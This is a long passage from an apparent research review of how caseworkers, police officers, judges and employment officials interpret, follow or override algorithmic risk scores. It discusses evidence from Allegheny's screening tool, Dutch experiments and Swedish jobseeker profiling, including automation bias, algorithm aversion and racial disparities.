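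Caseworkers responded with what Saxena and Guha call repair work, the extra labour of making a tool's output fit the situation. When CANS recommended a residential centre and none had room, staff altered the ratings so that the child could go somewhere else. One child became severely unwell every holiday season, but the tool covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the ratings in advance. Foster parents' pay fell as a child improved, which penalised those who had helped most, so staff also exaggerated needs to keep foster parents from giving up a child.

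Each change may have been good for the child, but an official who reads the ratings a year later can't tell whether staff gave a high one because of the child's behaviour or the foster parents' rent. Saxena and Guha do not count how often staff changed ratings, so it is unclear how common the problem is, even at this one agency.

### Reading a score of 19

Suppose a team gets a score of 19 for a nine-year-old girl from a tool like those in Colorado. Her file contains seven reports from 2017 to 2020, all about her father's drinking. The new report comes from a neighbour, who saw her walk to school one cold morning without a coat. A competent reader would ask:

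- *Whose score is it?* The screen may show the highest score in the household. Here the 19 is the girl's own.
- *What does it predict, and how often does that happen?* It predicts foster care within two years. In this invented county, the chart gives a rate of 30% for a 19.
- *Where does it come from?* Probably from the seven old reports. The team checks that they concern this family and finds that two teachers and a nurse made them, so they are unlikely to be part of a quarrel between parents.
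- *What has changed since?* The father moved out in 2021. The mother says so, and the school confirms it.
- *What does the new report add?* Very little. The girl owns a coat and had left it in her classroom.
- *What may the agency do?* One morning without a coat does not meet the state's definition of neglect, so the team has no grounds to investigate. It can offer the mother voluntary help.

The age of the reports is a weak reason to discount the 19, because a model like the Douglas one can already take it into account. The father's departure is a better reason, because nobody entered it in the database. The file could then say:

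> About 30 in 100 children with a score of 19 enter foster care within two years. This score probably reflects seven reports from 2017 to 2020 about the father's drinking. It does not account for today's report or for the father leaving the home in 2021, which the school has confirmed.

The team would add that it is closing the report because the allegation, even if true, would not legally be neglect. The next reader of a shorter note, such as "19, old history, closed", could not tell whether the team thought the score was wrong or had no power to act on it.

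In Allegheny the same entry would have been wrong. The model there used the type of allegation. At the time of the studies, a placement score of 18 or more led to an investigation unless a supervisor overrode it. One supervisor said staff were puzzled when nothing in a new report seemed to justify a 19. They saw only the score on the screen, though the explanation may have been in the family's records.

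### Whether experience helps

Staff who have screened thousands of reports might read a score better than newcomers. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) studied 28,736 reports that 76 Allegheny screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019, excluding those where the rules gave staff no choice. Eleven senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. Sixteen junior screeners started after it arrived and also handled at least 300 each. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

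Reports handled by senior screeners led to investigations far more often than those handled by junior screeners. At a score of 13, about average, the gap was 12 percentage points. About 6 points remained after Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the people and allegations on the report, the month and the supervisor. Senior screeners also followed the score slightly less closely. The chance of an investigation rose by 0.8 percentage points with each extra point on the scale for their reports, compared with 1.1 for junior screeners' reports.

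None of this shows that the senior screeners judged better. Suppose 100 reports have the same score and ten of them involve serious danger. A junior screener picks 40 for investigation, including five of the ten. A senior screener picks the same 40 and six more. If those six include three of the dangerous cases the junior screener missed, the senior screener has noticed something important. But six reports drawn at random from the remaining 60 would include half a dangerous case on average. If the senior screener's six extra picks do no better than that, the senior screener is just more cautious, and five or six more families go through a needless investigation.

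Cheng and Chouldechova had no good record of which children came to harm, so they do not claim to measure the quality of decisions. Supervisors also told them that experienced staff sometimes got the more complex reports, which could explain part of the gap. The senior screeners had stayed in a job that many leave, so they may have differed from the junior ones in more than experience.

A computing fault provides a more direct test. For more than two years it made many scores wrong, usually too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records. When a score was too low, they recommended more investigations than its value alone would suggest. Where the score did not make an investigation mandatory, the increase was 14 to 15 percentage points for senior, junior and temporary staff. What senior screeners had learned before the tool arrived did not make them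 measurably better at compensating for these errors.

### Analysts who interpret the output

Some agencies have specialists interpret the output so that decision-makers don't have to. The Dutch police did this with an algorithm that predicts where and when crimes are likely to occur. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022) is a 31-month study of the intelligence officers who explained its predictions to police managers. The officers at first passed on the predictions and later began interpreting them. They could not find out how the algorithm reached its predictions, and in the end they substituted their own judgements.

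Those judgements may well have been better than the predictions. But a manager who thinks a patrol plan comes from the algorithm will weigh it differently from one officer's opinion. An analyst should therefore report the output first and add any disagreement separately, with a reason. The analyst also needs the same four kinds of knowledge, because otherwise the score is still being interpreted by someone who doesn't understand the tool.

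Managers also cannot assume that the system's builders have already dealt with the difficult questions. *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 21 people who work on data systems for the Dutch police and observations of four of their online meetings. These professionals had real freedom in their work and knew that it affected values such as privacy and fairness, but they often played down their own responsibility for the results.

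### Training and loss of skill

Before Allegheny launched its tool in August 2016, it gave staff a single three-hour session. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the session explained what risk modelling is, how the developers had built the model and how well it predicted. Years later, the staff who spoke to Kawakami and colleagues remembered learning how to run the score, but few recalled anyone telling them what went into it. Several had joined after the launch.

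The Wisconsin agency gave staff much more support with its own tool, 7ei. Staff use it to rate a case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the triggers of past trauma, and to follow the ratings over time. The agency gives continuing training on trauma, provides a clinical supervisor caseworkers can consult, and holds meetings where experienced staff go through the ratings with newer colleagues. Most of the staff Saxena and Guha interviewed liked 7ei. Although the agency had trained and certified them to fill in CANS, they disliked it because nobody had prepared them for the conflicts that arose once the state used it to set pay and placements. The two tools also differ in purpose, so it's unclear how much the training affected staff's opinions.

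A three-hour session can cover the tool and perhaps the numbers. Knowledge of families, law and local services takes longer to acquire, and an agency with high turnover keeps losing it. A programme director in Wisconsin said she could hire only new graduates, but a home visit requires someone who knows what to ask.

The opposite worry is that a tool will erode the skills staff already have. At the Danish workshop, one caseworker compared it to finding your way around Copenhagen after years of relying on GPS. Another thought that people who could get advice from a system would ask their colleagues less. Most of the caseworkers there had not used the tools they were worried about. The Allegheny figures give these fears limited support. Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior ones but compensated for wrong scores just as well. However, the screeners had used the tool for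 less than two years by then, which may be too short for skills to fade.

Grimon and Mills (2025) take the concern seriously but think child protection caseworkers could instead improve by using the tool. Caseworkers contribute knowledge that the tool lacks, and studies in other fields have found that people can learn to make better decisions by working with AI. Grimon and Mills leave the question to longer evaluations. Until then, new staff need the most attention, because they may never learn to assess a report without a score. Opening the score last, as the Douglas teams do, gives new staff that practice every morning.

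## When the score is wrong: following it, ignoring it, correcting it

Even an official who understands a tool will sometimes get a wrong score from it, because a record is missing or because a fact outside the records matters more than anything in them. The official can then make any of three errors, and each takes a different kind of evidence to establish:

| Error | What the official does | What would count as evidence |
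|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follows advice despite good evidence against it, or fails to act because the tool gave no warning | The official decides wrongly with the advice, but rightly on the same case without it |
| Algorithm aversion | Discounts advice that is more accurate than the official's own judgement | Over many cases with known outcomes, departing from the tool makes decisions worse |
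| Selective adherence | Follows advice that fits a prior belief or stereotype and sets other advice aside | The same advice and the same facts lead to different decisions when only the person's group changes |

Automation bias takes two forms. One is an error of commission, as when a team investigates a family because the score is 19, even though the file shows that the old reports are about another family. The other is an error of omission, such as overlooking a bruise because the score is 3.

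Researchers can't infer any of these errors from a high rate of agreement with a tool. The Swedish employment tool recommended independent search in about nine of every ten decisions, so a caseworker who gave everyone independent search without looking at the screen would agree with it about 90% of the time. A caseworker who considered each case carefully and usually found the tool right could have the same rate. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because ignoring a poor tool is good judgement. Researchers need cases where the tool is wrong or other evidence contradicts it.

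Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from cockpits and hospitals. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that people there are usually diagnosing something that already exists, such as a fault in a machine. Researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, where any tool is bound to make mistakes. Allocation scores are forecasts, so officials may be at least as likely to ignore them as to obey them. Child protection teams work under time pressure, which increased overreliance in the studies the paper reviews, but they also have to answer for their decisions, which reduced it.

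### Two opinions of a teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three Dutch experiments in which a score conflicted with other evidence. Participants played members of a high school's board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Dutch school boards include lay volunteers, so ordinary citizens were reasonable participants. For each teacher, a table showed a personnel officer's short written review and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst review.

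Participants read that the score had proved 95% accurate. The researchers told a random half that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it and the rest that consultants had. If people defer more to algorithms than to consultants, more of the first group should have dismissed the teacher who scored 4.

| Date | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
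| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens are small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed identical advice from people, a difference that would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.006). So none of the experiments found automation bias, and the third found something closer to algorithm aversion.

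The design could have missed one kind of automation bias because it put the contrary evidence beside the score, and people who over-trust a machine often never look for such evidence. A busy official with a thick file might not reach the page that contradicts the score. The task also had no right answer. Participants who believed the 95% figure had a good reason to follow the score, yet about nine in ten did not, whoever had produced it.

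To test selective adherence, the second and third experiments varied the name of the teacher with a score of 4. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw "El Amrani", a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the teacher when the name was Moroccan and 8.6% did when it was Dutch. The difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, compared with 0.083 in a two-sided test).

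Most of that gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. They dismissed 12.9% of the teachers with the Moroccan name and 6.2% of those with the Dutch name. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The sample was too small to show that the source of the advice mattered, but these numbers are weak evidence that people use an algorithm's advice selectively. Because El Amrani always had the lowest score, the experiment also can't separate selective use of the advice from prejudice that might have led participants to dismiss her with any score. Giving her the 8 in some versions would have separated the two.

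The pattern reversed among civil servants, of whom 5.0% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% dismissed the one with the Dutch name. They took the survey in the weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government. The tax authorities had selected benefit claims for checking with an algorithm that used nationality as one of its criteria, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the survey asked for an example of an algorithm in government.

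Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal taught officials to watch for discrimination, at least for a while. The scandal probably also explains their reluctance to follow the algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. But officials may also have wanted to look fair in a survey run by a government-linked panel, and nobody had given civil servants the same test before the scandal. The result therefore can't show that civil servants are generally less prone to stereotyping than citizens.

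### Where the robbers will go

An official's prior belief can also come from experience. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen) tested this in 2021 with 124 Dutch police officers, who worked through up to three invented crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The suspects were fleeing, and the officer had to choose between two places to wait for them. A mock AI system recommended one.

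The researchers had asked other officers beforehand which place they would choose from experience. Robbers of cash machines, for instance, almost always leave in fast cars by the highway. The system recommended the place near the highway to some participants and the other place to the rest. Whether it also gave a reason was random. The reason for the place near the highway was that robbers often flee that way, and the reason for the other place was that waiting there would stop them from reaching the next town.

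Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7:

| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched police experience | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Across the 294 answers, officers trusted matching advice about 0.4 points more, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Giving a reason had no measurable effect, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports the same preference for matching advice among psychologists who received triage recommendations.

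Even advice that went against officers' experience scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust advice only when it confirms what they already thought. The officers' preference for confirming advice isn't necessarily a bias. An officer who has good reason to expect robbers on the highway also has good reason to doubt a system that sends the patrol elsewhere. The suspects were invented, so the experiment can't show whether the officers' doubts were sound.

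If officials judge advice by whether it matches their own view, they will catch some of a tool's errors but not the ones they share. Officials who are wrong will also be hard to correct, even with a well-tested, unbiased tool.

### Uneven responses to the same tool

Green and Chen also looked for racial differences in *Disparate Interactions*, their first experiment about defendants awaiting trial. They measured how far the model's prediction moved people's estimates, on a scale from 0 (the average unaided estimate) to 1 (the model's prediction). When the prediction was lower than the unaided estimate, the shift was about the same for Black and white defendants, at 0.61 and 0.60. When it was higher, the shift was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. For example, if unaided participants put a defendant's risk at 30% on average and the model put it at 40%, participants who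 saw the prediction would give an average estimate of 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a white one.

On average, predictions of higher risk raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. The 1.2-point gap is small in absolute terms, but it arose even though the model didn't use race and was well calibrated.

Participants also went above the model's prediction more often for Black defendants than for white defendants (30% of the time against 22%) and below it less often (29% against 37%). Once Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' records, race itself had no measurable link to these departures. Participants were adding risk for earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings, which the model had already counted. This double counting can produce a racial gap on its own, because such records were more common among the Black defendants.

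Participants couldn't tell when the model was doing well. Its accuracy varied a good deal depending on which 25 defendants each person saw, but people's ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had actually been. More confident participants made slightly worse predictions. The ten who said they simply followed the model did better on average than the nine who said they ignored it, so copying it was not automation bias here.

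Judges have more information, but they may respond unevenly to scores too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's study of Kentucky's bail courts, in which judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants.

### The fault in Allegheny County

A computing fault in Allegheny County's tool accidentally gave staff wrong scores about real children, which no agency could ethically do as an experiment. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with five earlier reports, for example, could enter the model as a family with none.

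De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen. They left out reports the county had to investigate by law and reports about families with an open case, since staff had no choice about those. In a longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova give the counts for 10,946 reports up to December 2017. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and right in 22%. Most errors were small, and some mismatches arose only because the county updated its records after the call.

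The test depends on staff having paid some attention to the tool, because people who ignore all scores also ignore wrong ones, and staff had done so. The county flagged reports with a foster-care score of 18 or more, and only a supervisor could close a flagged report. After the launch, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for reports that deserved the flag and fell from 61% to 49% for other reports.

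Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the score blindly, they would have treated all reports showing the same score alike. The results of the investigations tended to support their choices. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services from the county, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Accepting a family for services is another agency decision rather than a measure of harm, but the agency makes it after someone has visited the home.

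The missing flags also did little damage. Of the 2,849 reports that should have shown a flag, 1,958 did not, and staff investigated these about as often as the ones that did. Most still showed a fairly high score, which may partly explain this.

A false zero mostly lowers the score of a family that has a history, so Fogliato and colleagues also compared reports with the same *true* score, allowing for the allegation and the screener. The odds of an investigation were still about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. If staff had merely worked out the correct score, they would have treated the two groups alike. They were evidently responding to something else about the families with understated scores, and the higher rate of services afterwards suggests that they were right to do so.

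Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Only 41 reports were flagged by mistake, but the odds that staff investigated them were about 2.4 times those for similar unflagged reports, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With so few reports, this is only weak evidence of automation bias. Such a bias is plausible, though, because staff had to ask a supervisor before closing a flagged report but needed no special permission to investigate it.

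### What the screeners could see

The screeners had heard the call or read what the caller said, and they could open the same county records that the faulty queries had misread. A screener who saw a score of 12 and five earlier reports in the file had a reason to worry, whether or not the 12 looked odd. Many had also learned to read those records before the score was introduced.

The order of work probably helped. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that a screener gathered the information, assessed the risk and made a recommendation before running the tool. The supervisor, who made the final decision, then had both the score and an opinion formed without it.

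The screeners could make good decisions in cases where the score was wrong without noticing the fault. This matters to an agency because sensible decisions in individual cases can hide a fault that needs repair. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted the false zeros if the screen had listed the model's inputs. They also see a risk that staff would have trusted the list and stopped reading the original records.

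Judges in Maryland responded differently to errors in sentencing recommendations. De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high. In Allegheny, staff were best at correcting scores that were too low. Officials do not seem to be generally better at catching errors in one direction. Which errors they catch probably depends on what else they know and on the consequences they would face for a mistake.

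### The racial gap in Allegheny

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide. They assumed that it would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, the range it labelled high risk. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, recalculated the results:

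| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The original paper had put the gap at 9 points for staff with the tool and 20 for the tool alone, so the main finding held in the new data. It also doesn't depend entirely on the cutoff of 15. When Fogliato and colleagues had the simulated tool select the same overall share of reports for investigation as staff did, it selected 66% of reports that named a Black child and 51% of other reports, while staff selected 62% and 53%.

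A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. If staff had followed the simulated tool in half of all cases and tossed a coin in the rest, they would have investigated about 59% of Black children and 50% of white children. That is half the gap that always following the tool would have produced, even though staff would have used no judgement. When staff follow an unequal score less closely, their decisions will usually be less unequal, whatever their reason for departing from it.

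In interviews with Cheng and colleagues, staff explained that they weighed everything they knew about a family and allowed for information the tool didn't have. A GroupLens blog post about the study (2022) quotes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on a family's situation today. But Fogliato and colleagues found that, at a given score, reports naming a Black child were more likely to lead to an investigation, both before and after the launch. The overall racial gap was still smaller than the tool's because staff also weighed things other than the score.

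Outcomes would show whether those other things were good reasons, but the evidence here is inconclusive. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was better, and they add that staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

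Studies differ on whether the tool narrowed the racial gap compared with earlier practice. Fogliato and colleagues found no real change. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. In the larger Colorado county's trial, Grimon and Mills found that access to a score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-scoring children.

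### Errors that officials can and cannot catch

Officials have the best chance of catching an error in a single case when they have evidence that did not pass through the tool. The Allegheny screeners had the call, the file and the experience to interpret both. The chance falls if any of these is missing. A new screener with two minutes and no access to the records would have had little to go on except the wrong score.

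Evidence does not help much if the official makes the same mistake as the tool. In the Dutch benefits scandal, tax staff checked every flagged claim by hand and could ask families for more information, but they were suspicious of the same families the tool flagged. According to press reports that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

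Errors spread thinly over a whole group are harder still to notice, even for a careful and unprejudiced official. Suppose a tool gives some group of jobseekers a 20% chance of long-term unemployment when the true figure is 15%. No single case would look wrong. A caseworker tracking 100 of them would expect 20 to stay unemployed and would find about 15, but even if the forecast were correct, 15 or fewer would do so about one time in eight. An agency with records on 5,000 such people would expect 1,000 and find about 750, a difference far too large to be chance. Only the agency can find this error, and it has to check its records to do so.

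## When officials depart from the recommendation

An *override* is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. It is hard to judge whether an override was right, because nobody can see what would have happened if the official had followed the recommendation. Suppose the Swedish tool recommends a programme for a jobseeker, but the caseworker leaves her to look for work alone. If she has a job four months later, the programme might have found her one in two months. If she is still unemployed, the programme might have failed too.

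### The missing outcomes

The gap in the records is worst in bail courts, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a hearing if released. To compare a judge with a tool, a researcher needs that information for the defendants the judge detained but the tool would have released. Released defendants with the same score are a poor substitute. The judge may have released them because they seemed more reliable, so their record would make the tool look better than it is. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

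Swedish jobseekers who register online are assigned to caseworkers largely by chance. They choose a time for their first meeting but not a caseworker, and the service spreads the booked times among its staff without any system. Caseworkers therefore see similar mixes of jobseekers. Rambjer found that jobseekers' age, education and country of birth were almost unrelated to how often their caseworker overrode the tool.

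Differences between caseworkers then make it possible to estimate how a tool's recommendations would perform. Consider an invented example involving all the jobseekers for whom the tool would recommend independent search. Caseworkers who leave 80% of this group to search alone see 60% of the whole group find work, and caseworkers who leave 90% alone see 58%. If the trend continues, a caseworker who left all of them alone would see 56%. That caseworker would be following the tool's recommendation every time, so 56% is an estimate of the tool's own result. The method requires no assumption about how well the programmes work, but it does assume that the trend holds beyond the range of real caseworkers, who left between 71% and 97% of their jobseekers to search alone.

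The comparison also has to hold constant the share of jobseekers whom caseworkers leave alone. A caseworker who leaves only the strongest half alone will see a higher proportion of them find work than one who leaves nine in ten alone, even if both judge people equally well.

### What Swedish caseworkers changed

Rambjer applied the method to 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made at central offices in 2022. These caseworkers only assess jobseekers and assign them to independent search or a programme. Private companies provide the coaching and another unit checks on job searches, so a caseworker affects a jobseeker's prospects mainly through the assignment. On average, caseworkers overrode the tool in 13.5% of cases, counting only the choice between independent search and any programme.

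If caseworkers had always followed the tool, they would have left 91% of jobseekers to search alone, and 56.6% of those would have been in full-time work within six months. They actually left 87.4% alone, and 56.5% of those found such work. They should have done better than the tool, because they left fewer people alone and could have given the extra places to those with the weakest prospects. If the tool's ranking had been used to leave the same share alone, employment in that group would have been 1.3 percentage points higher. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the tool on this measure.

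The allocation was therefore less need-based: some people with poor prospects had to manage alone while others with better prospects got places. Caseworkers still did about half a point better than a random draw would have done. (One sentence in the paper puts them below random, but its table and its arithmetic put them above.)

The agency's own cutoffs lowered the result on this measure by almost as much. A ranking by the raw score would have beaten a random draw by 2.8 points, but the agency's ranking, with cutoffs that rise with time out of work, beat it by only 1.8. The agency may have thought the loss was justified because it helped people who had already waited a long time.

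A slightly larger sample shows where the departures occurred:

| Recommendation | Searched alone | Job search assistance | Intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Nearly three-quarters of the people recommended for intensive support apparently didn't get it, but some of these cases may not be overrides. The agency's data contain no single record of the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer counted people as searching alone if they started no programme within three months. Someone who waited four months for a language course, or who found a job before the course began, would look like an override.

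Caseworkers departed from the tool most often when a score was close to the cutoff, although they couldn't see the score. They overrode about 70% of recommendations for jobseekers just below the cutoff. The recommendation flips at the cutoff, but the share of jobseekers who actually searched alone rises smoothly through it, so the recommendation seems to have made no difference for borderline jobseekers. That is sensible enough, since two people with scores of 0.19 and 0.21 have nearly the same prospects.

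Allocating places less by need could still be a good choice if they went to people who gained more from them. To test this, Rambjer compared jobseekers whose caseworkers often overrode recommendations with those whose caseworkers seldom did. Moving from no overrides to the average rate lowered the share of all jobseekers in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. Over 12 months, the estimated loss was about half as large and could be due to chance, partly because fewer than half of the cases had a full year of data. Earnings were about 3% lower over both periods.

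Caseworkers gave out more places than the tool recommended, and people on a course have less time to look for work, so some loss in the first months is expected. But most of the loss came from whom the caseworkers chose. The benefits of a vocational course may also take more than a year to appear, which these data could not show.

### Immigrants, natives and the cost of evening out

The tool recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, but caseworkers gave one to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives. This cut the gap from 9.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely because caseworkers gave programmes to more natives than the tool recommended. Rambjer regards this as a correction of the tool's bias towards immigrants.

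Officials' overrides seem to have lowered natives' full-time employment. At the average override rate, the estimated drop at six months is about 1.6 percentage points. For immigrants the estimated drop is 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance too, so the study does not establish that overrides reduced employment only among natives.

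It is also unclear how much of the tilt was a mistake. Under Rambjer's benchmark, if natives are 1.3 times as likely as immigrants to find work, immigrants should get places 1.3 times as often as natives. The tool recommended places for immigrants 2.4 times as often. But a strict cutoff turns a modest difference in average prospects into a large difference in how often each group is selected, so even an accurate tool that selected only the weakest tenth of jobseekers could fail this test. If part of the tilt reflected real need, that would help explain why evening it out did not raise employment.

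The tool recommended programmes slightly more often for women than for men (9.7% against 8.4%), but caseworkers gave them more often to men (14.3% against 12.3%). Rambjer counts this as a new bias against women.

### The reasons they gave

Caseworkers had to record a reason only when they departed from a recommendation of job search assistance. They recorded 3,161 reasons, 86% in their own words and the rest from a list of eight. Rambjer read and sorted the free text, then looked at what happened to the people who searched alone instead of receiving assistance. A randomly chosen group of jobseekers would have had an employment rate of 55.6%.

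| Recorded reason | Cases | Full-time work within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job or will soon start one | 1,164 | 79% |
| Likely to find work | 502 | 62% |
| Gets help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 38% |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 24% |

In about three-quarters of the cases in the table, the reason given was based on the agency's eligibility criteria rather than a forecast. Under those criteria, people are normally ineligible for a programme if they have part-time work or a job starting within 90 days, sit on a company's board or already get help elsewhere. The tool did not apply the criteria, so following it would have given places to people whom the agency's guidelines excluded. A caseworker who turned down a company director for this reason had not misjudged the case, even if the director stayed unemployed.

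Rambjer doubts that poor prediction fully explains the caseworkers' weaker results, but the main argument, which is based on the second row, is flawed. People whom caseworkers thought likely to find work did so 6.8 points more often than a random draw. Rambjer argues that these people should have done worse than random if bad forecasts explained the entire loss. But a caseworker can beat a random draw and still predict less well than the tool. The evidence is also weak, because one table gives 502 such cases and another only 69, and a random draw may be the wrong comparison for jobseekers who had by then been out of work for months. The other rows support Rambjer's doubt better because they show caseworkers who were not trying to predict anything.

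Another explanation is that caseworkers tried to pick the people who would gain most from a programme and picked badly. This fits the two main results, that allocation was based less on need and that employment was lower. Deference to jobseekers may have contributed. Caseworkers could insist on a programme and refer anyone who refused to the unit that decides on sanctions, but in 195 cases they let the person search alone, and only about a quarter of these people found full-time work. It is also unknown whether the programme would have helped them.

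The recorded reasons cover a small part of officials' departures. Of the nearly 20,000 departures in the table of recommendations, by far the largest group was the 10,953 people who got intensive support instead of independent search. Officials did not have to give a reason for these departures, and the extra places for natives came from this group.

Caseworkers who outperformed the tool were not measurably more experienced or better paid than the rest. They overrode it slightly less often, in 12.2% of cases compared with 13.9%. They were better at spotting who could manage without a programme. Of the people they sent to programmes, 25% had full-time work after a year, compared with 33% of those their colleagues sent.

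### Bail judges and what the better ones used

Rambjer took the method from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Which judge heard a case depended largely on the shift. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one, or 18% of all recommendations.

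By law, these judges have a narrower aim than Swedish caseworkers. They should release most people while preventing missed hearings and new arrests, and may consider only what bears on those risks. An override that fails to reduce misconduct therefore can't be defended as serving another permitted goal.

If judges had released the same share of defendants but followed the tool's ranking, misconduct among those released would have been 2.4 percentage points lower. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool. An estimated 69% did worse than a random draw, though the margin of error is wide. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues still reports that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better.

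The judges chose whom to release so poorly that 15.9% of those released missed a hearing or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 15 cases per 100 defendants rather than 13, because the judges released only 83 of every 100.

Luck does not fully explain why some judges did better than others. A judge who did one point worse than the tool in the first half of the period did about 0.7 points worse in the second half, on average. Better and weaker judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Experience, party and a law degree made no measurable difference, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

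The difference between stronger and weaker judges seems to lie in how they used information that the tool lacked. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that gave the score along with other facts, such as the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's concerns, which predict more. They also overreacted after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable fall in misconduct.

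Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what mattered when they set money bail. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. With so few judges, these differences are only suggestive, but an agency might be able to teach officials which factors to weigh.

An agency might prefer to let only its better officials override recommendations, but it would first have to identify them. Even after three and a half years, the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to do that reliably.

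### Making overrides harder

If most overrides make matters worse and only a few are valuable, an agency may want to make overriding harder. This helps only if it stops more bad overrides than good ones. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* describes how a recommendation can become a default that is hard to depart from. Making departures harder should reduce overrides, but an official who fears blame may first give up the unusual, well-founded ones. Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges facing re-election followed the tool more often, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

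How rarely officials override a recommendation is weak evidence of whether a rule letting them do so works. Clerks in Poland's former system for sorting jobseekers into three profiles could change the profile the computer assigned, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They may have agreed with nearly all the profiles, or they may have lacked the time or confidence to object. Swedish caseworkers overrode their tool at least thirteen times as often, but did not improve on it.

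Until April 2023, a Swedish caseworker who wanted to give someone job search assistance against the tool's recommendation needed a committee's permission. Rambjer's table shows no such override among about 124,000 decisions in which one was possible. The agency bought this service from private companies at prices tied to the score, and without the approval rule, it could have filled with people who needed little help. A second opinion may also catch a caseworker's mistake.

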